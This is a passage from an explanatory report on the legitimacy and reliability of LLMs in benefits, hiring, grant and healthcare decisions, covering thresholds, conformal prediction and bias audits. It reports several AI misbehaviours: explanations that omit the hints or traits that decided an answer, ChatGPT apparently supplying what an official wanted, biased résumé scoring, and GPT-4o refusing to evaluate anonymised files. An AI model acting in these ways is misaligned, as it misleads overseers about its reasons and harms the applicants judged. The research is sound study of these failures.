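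An accuracy test would count the refusal as correct if Lima did not meet the residence condition, even though the refusal was based on an invented figure. But the office would have been right only by luck, and the same tool will invent figures about people who do qualify. Lima might spend months disproving the 500 metres and then lose for a reason nobody had told her about. The false figure would also stay in her file and could lead the office to refuse her next claim, even if she met the residence condition by then.

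### What a proper justification requires

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue that software that takes over an organisation's work should meet the standards people expect of organisations. They reject the common defence of automated decisions that human minds are black boxes too, because individuals rarely decide alone who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Organisations make these decisions under formal rules, which they adopted partly because individual judgement is inconsistent and hard to inspect.

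Those standards require true and relevant evidence, a rule that serves the purpose of the decision, and a way for the person to learn the reasons and challenge them.

The chapter uses philosopher Kathleen Creel and legal scholar Deborah Hellman's distinction between two meanings of "arbitrary". A decision can be arbitrary because officials apply a rule inconsistently, so that similar people get different results. It can also be arbitrary because there is no good reason for the rule. For example, a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent, but the colour has nothing to do with winning races.

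Ordinary software applies a rule the same way every time, which removes inconsistency but doesn't fix a bad rule. An LLM may not even remove the inconsistency, since its answers can vary from run to run. Barocas and colleagues warn that programmers who turn an unclear policy into code may end up making policy themselves. An LLM also has to interpret every vague word in its instructions, and the office using it may not notice that there was a choice to make.

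The chapter also describes how conventional software accepts only the facts it has a field for, a problem LLMs could help with. In one system for allocating home carers, an assessor recorded no foot problems for a person because that person was an amputee. A tool that read the assessor's notes could have taken the amputation into account.

The argument for putting accuracy before reasons is strong when the person shares the tool's aim and is free to ignore its advice. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials show that patients get better, and a patient may sensibly prefer a more accurate triage tool to one that gives good explanations. The argument is weaker when a government refuses someone a benefit, because the claimant cannot ignore the refusal or apply to a different government. Barocas and colleagues explain that this is why US law often requires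 a rational basis for government decisions, while private companies are often free to decide badly.

A decision can be illegitimate even if it is accurate and unbiased. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) distinguish legitimacy, which concerns whether a system should have power over people at all, from fairness, which concerns how it should use that power. They argue that legitimacy comes first. An audit showing that a tool treats every group equally does not justify a decision that the organisation had no right to make, or one based on a criterion it was not allowed to use.

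### Why a model's explanation may not be the real one

Language systems can explain any output in fluent prose, but they generate the explanation word by word too. Nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the calculation behind the answer. An explanation written after the answer tends to be whatever would plausibly follow it. Reasoning written beforehand is more informative, because the answer can depend on it, but the model can still use a detail of the prompt that does not appear in the reasoning.

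An explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out something that affected the output. Researchers test for this by changing one detail of the input and checking whether the answer changes while the explanation omits that detail. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet gave unfaithful explanations in the hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks, because they never mentioned race or gender.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this more generally in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures are a poor guide to current rates, but they show that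 detailed written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

People also sincerely give reasons that had little to do with their decisions. Barocas and colleagues quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons because human decision-makers are inscrutable, not because anyone expects an accurate report of their thoughts. A written reason connects the decision to evidence that other people can check. If the refusal letter cites "walking distance of 500 metres, doctor's letter", Lima can quickly disprove it, however the caseworker or the model reached the decision.

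An unfaithful explanation can therefore still justify a decision if someone confirms that the evidence it cites is true and sufficient under the rule. Even then, something else, such as the applicant's name, may also have influenced the result, and an office has to use paired tests to find out.

### Rulings that cited invented cases

Courts publish their reasons, so outsiders can check a ruling more easily than most other decisions. In June 2025, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial court's order in a divorce because the order relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. The appeals judges suspected that generative AI had produced the citations. They sent the case back without deciding whether the wife should have won.

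A month later, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out false quotations and other errors. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October 2025, the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Wingate's corrected order still temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes.

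Wingate's decision may have been right both times, but the losing side had no fair way to answer the faulty version. The errors were found because the reasons were public and the parties had lawyers who looked up the citations. A claimant with a one-line refusal letter has neither public reasons to check nor a lawyer to check them. Invented cases are also easier to catch, since a database search exposes them, while someone has to read a real case to find that a model has described it wrongly.

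### The humanities grants

A US lawsuit has produced an unusually full record of how officials used a language model to justify decisions. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) reconstructs how officials made these decisions from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

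NEH staff had rated each grant by its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, who worked for the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He told it to start with yes or no and then explain, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. He copied the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to select grants for termination.

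When asked whether a whaling museum's new pavilion related "at all" to diversity, ChatGPT answered yes, because the museum wanted the experience to be "inclusive". It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. This is speculation, and the prompt is enough to explain the answers, since almost any project in the humanities relates "at all" to diversity if nobody defines the term.

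The process failed all three requirements. The evidence was a few lines of description. The rule was undefined and conflicted with the law that created the agency, in which Congress told it to support work on the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities. The letters to grant holders cited the agency's priorities, the president's agenda and an unspecified failure to comply with the grant's terms, but not ChatGPT's explanations. The letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare grants that plainly had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The government's first official record of the decision had 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. The evidence about ChatGPT emerged only after the court ordered the government to produce more.

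The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced spending. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", and the government's lawyers suggested that any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that nobody had identified a case in which Fox rejected its explanation and spared the grant. She ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced the ruling on 7 May 2026. The case is now before a federal appeals court, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

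It is less clear how many grants were cancelled because of ChatGPT's answers. McMahon counts 1,057 that the government terminated as related to DEI. But DOGE also used keyword searches and treated grants from the Biden years as suspect, sparing only about 40 of the Biden-era grants. Many of the others would probably have been cancelled whatever ChatGPT answered, in which case it mostly supplied reasons for decisions DOGE was already inclined to make.

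A more accurate model would not have made the terminations lawful. One grant funded a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans in 1873. ChatGPT's description of the film as being about Black civil rights was accurate, but the judge held that the government could not cancel a grant for that reason.

### Medicare's prior-approval pilot

The public knows much less about individual decisions in a new pilot in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Medicare has traditionally paid for most treatments without approving them in advance. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington that requires advance approval for 15 treatments. Doctors upload their reasons to an online portal, and an AI system assesses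 the request. A different private technology company supplies the system in each state.

The government says it chose treatments that doctors often overuse or that carry a higher risk of fraud and waste. It cites an estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. Doctors should receive a decision within 72 hours, and a clinician at the company must review any denial the AI makes.

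Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition, was denied a steroid injection three times, even though his doctors sent more documents after the first denial. After the third denial, he learned that AI was involved and concluded that no person had made the decision. The Washington State Medical Association told Knowles that some patients had waited four weeks or longer. Doctors also complained that some of the companies were hard to reach or struggled to explain their denials.

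Magnuson believes that AI alone refused him, but under the government's rules a clinician should have reviewed all three denials. The clinician may have examined the file carefully or only glanced at it before approving the denial, and the experiments on human review make either plausible. The denials could also have been correct, if the injection did not meet Medicare's criteria. Even then, his doctors needed to know which criterion was not met so they could supply the missing evidence or try another treatment.

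The relevant comparison is with the old practice of paying without a prior check, which spared patients the wait but wasted money and exposed some people to procedures they did not need. Doctors who earn money from a procedure are also not neutral judges of whether it is necessary. The complaints establish that some patients have suffered from delays, but not how common this is or whether the pilot does more harm than good. Answering those questions would require the government to publish waiting times, the reasons for denials, the share of denials reversed on appeal and the health of patients who went without treatment.

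### When many organisations share an arbitrary rule

Arbitrary decisions are common, and people can recover from most of them. If an employer throws out a good application because of its font, the applicant can try the next employer. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness is usually not a moral problem in itself, but becomes one when many organisations use the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, because a person can then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. Barocas and colleagues, however, think that anyone who makes high-stakes decisions owes people a justification, even if those people can apply elsewhere.

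When employers share a tool, its errors can fall on the same people every time. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them, for a total of 1,000 wrong rejections. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so probably nobody is rejected by all five. If all five use the same tool with the same settings, it rejects the same 200 people every time, and they receive all 1,000 wrong rejections.

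The problem is older than AI. A credit score that many lenders use can have the same effect, and so can a widespread requirement for a university degree. A national benefits agency has this problem from the start, because a claimant it refuses has nowhere else to apply.

Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions so that the same people do not always lose. This makes the most sense for candidates near the cut-off, whom the tool can barely tell apart. Randomness would make decisions about clearly stronger and weaker candidates worse, and it would not help if the criterion were illegitimate.

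### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, including Creel, 2026) tested the idea on real applicants. The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all of them. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks, and the system did not read text. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The models recommended about 58% of applications.

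Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the warning line of 0.8. But combining different jobs can hide bias, as these invented figures show. They are based on an example in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of the study.

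| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately and found that 10.6% of those with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants that was statistically significant after correction. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian candidates, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the screening for these positions had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have passed. The company had tried to remove bias from every model. The researchers did not know how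 well the games predicted performance at work, so the low ratios justify investigation but do not prove unlawful discrimination.

The study also counted how many people the system rejected from every position they applied to. For comparison, the researchers calculated how often this would happen if each position kept its own rejection rate but decided independently of the others. This baseline is the product of the rejection rates:

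(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *sₖ*)

Here *s* is the share of applicants that a position recommends and *k* is the number of applications. As a rough guide, if four positions each rejected the average 41.8% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all of them. The actual share rejected everywhere was 10% among people who applied to four positions and 4% among those who applied to ten. The exact baseline allows for differences between positions, and the observed rate was significantly higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

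The 4% represents about 21 people, because 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is more reliable because it represents about 3,600 people out of 35,712. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one position that pymetrics screened.

Some people are weaker candidates for most jobs, and independent human recruiters would also reject them repeatedly. The baseline treats applicants as interchangeable, so there can be more rejections than it predicts without the rejections being arbitrary. The researchers had no separate measure of applicants' ability and acknowledge that this affects the finding.

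They also applied the baseline to Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious applications, and the share of applicants whom every employer rejected matched the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, so the experiment had no consistently weak candidates. Its rejections could look independent even if the same employers would largely agree about real applicants.

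A simulation provides better evidence that applicants were not simply unsuitable. It ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. It then limited each person to models that had screened people with overlapping applications. Applicants needed 25 applications before their chance of being rejected by all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

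One likely cause is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache could have that result used in every application for most of a year. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, so a person who applied to two of them received the same score from both, though few people did.

### Whether shared language models would do the same

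Job candidates screened by an LLM can at least rewrite their résumés between applications. Employers also use different job descriptions and instructions, which may lead the same model to different decisions. But hiring products from several vendors may all rely on the same LLM, whereas pymetrics trained a separate model for each client.

Different LLMs often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Choosing another vendor may therefore not give an applicant an independent second chance. But most of this evidence comes from exam-style questions, where people also find some wrong answers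 more tempting than others. The models also predate the current generation.

When companies use the same LLM to screen candidates, random variation in its answers makes them less likely to all reject the same person. The variation also means that each company treats people inconsistently, but a candidate rejected by chance at one may succeed at another. If developers make the model more consistent without correcting its mistakes, it will reject the same suitable people at every company that uses it.

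A vendor could measure this by running one set of résumés through several clients' settings and comparing the share that all of them reject with the share expected if their rejections were independent. It should count only candidates whom experienced recruiters, working without the tool, consider suitable for those jobs. Otherwise the test cannot distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct judgements.

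## Holding back uncertain outputs and checking the rest

An official with twenty-five claims to clear in a day cannot check every output thoroughly. Abstention, in which a system withholds an answer and passes the case to a person, lets the official concentrate on the cases the system is most likely to get wrong. But some wrong outputs come with high confidence, so an office also needs ways to check the outputs the system does not withhold.

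### When to act and when to refer

Suppose that a wrong action costs *C* and that referring a case to a person costs *R*, in the same units. If an output has a probability *p* of being right, acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average. Acting is the better choice when this is no more than *R*, which means

*p* ≥ 1 − *R*/*C*

If *C* is 100 and *R* is 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%. An output that is 97% likely to be right has an expected loss of 3, which is below *R*, so the system should act. At 90% the expected loss is 10, which is above *R*, so a person should decide. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970.

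Different mistakes need different confidence thresholds. If a wrong refusal is weighted at 100, a wrong approval at 20 and a referral at 5, a tool should refuse claims by itself only when it is more than 95% confident, but it can approve them above 75%. Someone has to choose the weights for wrong decisions, and the office has an incentive to set them low because it pays for the referrals, while claimants like Rosa Lima bear most of the harm from wrong refusals.

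The basic rule also assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes the reviewer's error rate in the calculation. If reviewers decide a share *h* of referred cases wrongly, a referral costs *R* + *hC*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *R*/*C* − *h*. With *h* at 4%, the threshold is 91% instead of 95%. An office should measure *h* on referred cases, since these tend to be harder than average.

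### Trading coverage for accuracy

Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate but leaves more work for people. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the standard definitions:

coverage = cases at or above the threshold ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong outputs at or above the threshold ÷ cases at or above the threshold

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) has results for 1,218 test prompts. The last column of the table applies the costs from the example above, assuming that people decide every referred case correctly.

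| Coverage | Outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Selective risk | Cases referred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% | 0 | 8,900 |
| 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% | 243 | 3,715 |
| 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% | 791 | 3,955 |

Referring the least confident fifth of the answers to officials (80% coverage) removes 64 of the 89 errors. Lowering coverage to 35% removes the other 25 but costs slightly more overall, because officials handle 548 more cases. If officials got 4% of referred cases wrong, the total cost would be 4,687 at 80% coverage and 7,119 at 35%. The true error rate at 35% coverage may also not be zero, since a model with a true error rate of 0.7% could plausibly get all 427 answers right.

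A vendor can make a weak tool look accurate by letting it answer only the easy cases. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods by their error rates at the same coverage, meaning the share of cases answered, and buyers should ask for the same comparison. They should also ask who controls when the tool declines to answer. As *GLiDE* explains, a model can learn in training to answer "I don't know", or the user can set a cut-off afterwards and refer every case that scores below it. An office can use both methods, but it can adjust only the cut-off itself.

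### Where the confidence comes from

The threshold is useful only if the office can estimate *p*. The method that takes the least computation is to average the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (short chunks of text) in its answer. This average measures how likely the wording is, not whether the statement is true, so "500 metres" and "half a kilometre" can receive very different scores. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities.

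The score also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing the preceding text. The average token score rose from 15% after the question alone to 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one also rose, from 57% to 76%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

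Another method is to prompt the model to state its confidence. In the same experiment, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 43 percentage points, compared with about 31 for token probabilities. Changing the preceding text changed which of the two measures looked better in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Stated confidence is particularly unreliable in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

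Larger models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence averages 0.1875.

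Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was newer than most of the others. An office that switches to a cheaper version of the same product may therefore lose reliable confidence scores. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it does not measure calibration alone. Some of the questions were deliberately odd, such as one about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.

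Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, though a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 responses from the GPT-4.1 family of models, with 50 responses per question, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of difficult science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall but less consistent, so agreement among its answers was a better guide to whether they were correct. When it reasoned in writing first, 28% of its consistent answers were wrong.

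GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but an exploratory check found similar overconfidence in Claude Opus 4.7 and two smaller Claude models. The questions are much harder than reading a number from a letter, so the 48% figure does not predict the error rate on benefit files. It does show that 80% agreement does not mean an 80% chance of being right.

Asking a model to check its own answer can also help. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage, meaning that it answered 80% of questions and withheld the rest, was 27.1% on one test with self-checking and 36.9% with average token probabilities. On another test the difference was smaller, 39.5% compared with 44.4%. Developers can also train models to be better calibrated, so that their confidence more closely matches their accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large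 Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training that cut the average calibration error from about 18 to 10 points on familiar kinds of questions and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar ones.

An office can use the raw score even if it is not a true probability. It can run the tool on past cases with verified answers and look for a cut-off above which 95% of outputs are right. This takes more cases than managers may expect. If 10 of the 200 outputs above the cut-off are wrong, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 9%.

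Most of these experiments used short questions with one correct answer, while a one-page summary may contain thirty separate claims. A single score for the whole page could hide one very doubtful figure, so each claim needs its own score.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of possible answers with a known error rate. Suppose a benefits office uses an LLM to sort letters into appeals, changes of circumstances and other letters. Appeals have a deadline, so a misfiled letter could cost a claimant the right to a review. The office would proceed as follows:

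1. Choose an acceptable error rate, here 10%.
2. Collect letters that officials have already sorted correctly and that nobody used to train the model, for example 99 of them.
3. Give each letter a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct category. A high score means that the model considered the correct category unlikely.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
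5. For each new letter, keep every category with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives a new letter an 85% chance of being an appeal, 10% of being a change of circumstances and 5% of being something else, only "appeal" stays on the shortlist, and the system can file the letter. If the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, the first two categories stay on the shortlist, and a person should read the letter. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* cites work by Straitouri and colleagues in which showing experts such a shortlist improved their decisions.

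The set is guaranteed to contain the correct category at least 90% of the time on average if the new letter comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones. The new letter's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce larger sets and therefore more referrals.

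The guarantee covers all the sets together, so the error rate can be higher among the letters that the system files by itself. Suppose the office receives 1,000 letters and the method leaves a single category for 500 of them. The 10% limit allows 100 errors, and if they all fell among those 500, the system would misfile 20% of the letters it handled alone. An office that wants to limit that error rate has to choose its cut-off for that purpose. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as meeting a limit on risk while answering as many cases as possible. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 99 calibration letters, the true figure for a given cut-off could easily be 85% or 95%.

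The assumption that future cases resemble past ones is the weakest part in practice. A new application form, a change in the law or an update to the model can make it false, and the sets will look the same as before. The office then has to collect new letters and repeat the calculation. Any mistakes in the sorted letters also affect the results, because the method treats the officials' answers as correct.

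Average coverage can also hide a group for which the method fails. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 letters were written in English and 100 were translated. If the sets contain the correct category for 837 English letters (93%) and 63 translated ones (63%), the total is 900, which meets the promised 90%. Calibrating each group separately can correct this. For a 10% error rate, the calculation needs at least nine sorted letters per group before it can exclude any category, and many more before the sets become useful. If the model is less certain about translated letters, separate calibration will send more of them to a person. Portuguese speakers would then get more accurate decisions but might wait longer for them.

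### Linking claims to their sources

The most direct way to check a summary is to compare each claim with the file. Software can split the summary into single claims, attach the passage that supports each one, and confirm that the passage appears in the file. It can also detect, without an LLM, that the summary gives 500 metres where the doctor's letter gives 50. But a person or another model has to judge whether a passage supports a more complicated claim. Claims that fail should go back to the caseworker with the passage, because silently deleting them would create omissions.

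Links don't show what the summary leaves out, so the office also needs to check that the summary includes the facts that matter under the rule. Neither check can restore words missing from Lima's transcript.

Contradictions can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer, since a model that asserts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that errors that are consistent with each other produce no contradiction. For example, if a transcript, a summary and a draft decision all state that Lima walks to the shop, they agree because each was copied from the one before.

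### Using a second model as a checker

Many products use a second LLM to check the first. This helps most if the two models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, which is a reason to doubt how much the check helps.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

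*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. The result is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the average judge.

The same figures show how many errors a second model might miss when checking the first. If two models each err on 8% of cases, both would err on 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, both would err on about 4.8%, so the second model would repeat about six in ten of the first one's mistakes.

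This is probably too pessimistic for checking a summary. Choosing the better of two responses is partly a matter of opinion, and a mistake in the reference answers would count as an error for every judge at once. A checker that has the doctor's letter also has an easier task. Still, buying the checker from a different company offers little protection by itself, because judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same one. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones made the errors more varied, and the group was then equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time.

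A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with a specialised decision model called Jev and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Human raters may also disagree on some of these cases.

Shared errors also distort measurements. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company. A vendor that uses an LLM to measure its product's error rate may therefore report too low a figure. An office should test the checker on outputs with known errors, including planted ones. It can then send rejected claims for review, but should not treat the claims that pass as verified.

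### Removing names and other clues

The simplest way to reduce bias is to hide the trait. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. The models rated the female versions 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the difference. This was inevitable because the male and female versions were then identical, but it confirms that the name caused the gap. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the files in which a privacy marker replaced the name, so its results had to be left out.

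Real résumés contain other clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities and hobbies to 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore. The 18 models they tested could identify the candidate's ethnicity almost perfectly, mostly from the languages. The models tended to favour the Chinese and white versions over the Malay and Indian ones. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged about six percentage points, both in direct comparisons and in how often a group's résumés received the top score for a job.

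Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, listed English as the only language on every résumé and varied the other details. Nine open models still identified the intended background 76% of the time, but their scores for minority and Anglo-Australian candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. When the models had to choose between two résumés, one group appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of another. The difference disappeared once the models could declare a tie.

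The two studies used different countries, models and clues, so they do not directly contradict each other. Tan and colleagues allowed ties in their comparisons, so forced choices cannot explain their result. But their top-score measure is sensitive to tiny differences, because a résumé that scores one point below the best counts as a loss. The studies support removing names, and also languages when the job does not require them. They give less reason to remove every hobby, which would discard information about the candidate for an uncertain benefit. Many offices cannot hide the trait anyway, such as those that conduct asylum interviews, which are largely about the applicant's background.

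### Instructions and scoring rubrics

Telling a model to ignore a trait is easy but unreliable. Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed their models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender. The gap fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed guide to fair hiring. With realistic company information, some combinations of model and instruction still produced gaps of up to 15 points. Asking a model for its reasons is also unreliable. In the study by Tan and colleagues, it made some models fairer and others less fair.

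Scoring rubrics, which make a model rate specific qualities separately, have a more mixed record because they can reduce one bias while strengthening another. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined a bias unrelated to race or sex. GPT-4o preferred candidates who expressed trust in AI over equally qualified ones who did not mention it, and the first group's wins exceeded its losses by 81% of comparisons. The researchers then had GPT-4o score skills, impact and professionalism, and record attitude to AI in a separate, unscored field. The margin fell to 14%, but GPT-4o's preference for candidates who did not mention AI over those who were sceptical of it grew from 13% to 63%.

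Rubrics also bring problems. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews research in which the order of the criteria, the labels for the scores and small changes in wording affected the results. There is little direct evidence on whether rubrics reduce racial or gender bias in current models, so an employer that adopts one should repeat its paired audit afterwards.

### Changing the model's internal representations

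Karvonen and Marks obtained the largest reductions by editing the model's calculations while it runs. At each layer of processing, an LLM represents text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. The researchers fed models texts about Black and white people, and about men and women, and found the average point for each group. The line between two averages gives a direction that corresponds to race or gender. Whenever the model processes a new file, the edit moves each point along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

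*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

Here *v* is the original point, *u* is the direction, ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the point's position along *u*, and *b* is the midpoint. If the two groups average 2 and 6 along *u*, the midpoint is 4, so a file at 5.5 moves to 4. Everything unrelated to that direction stays the same.

In four open models, the edit always reduced gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than one, including in the realistic settings where instructions had failed. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

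The method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so customers of closed commercial models cannot apply it themselves. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, in models that developers have since replaced. Their edit suits hiring, where race and gender should not matter, but it would be risky in a hospital, where a patient's sex can affect which diagnosis is likely.

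## Pilots, trials and monitoring after release

An office can set thresholds, check sources and run paired audits on old files before anyone depends on the tool. But it can learn what busy officials will do with the outputs, and whether the people affected end up better off, only by testing the tool in use.

### The stages of testing

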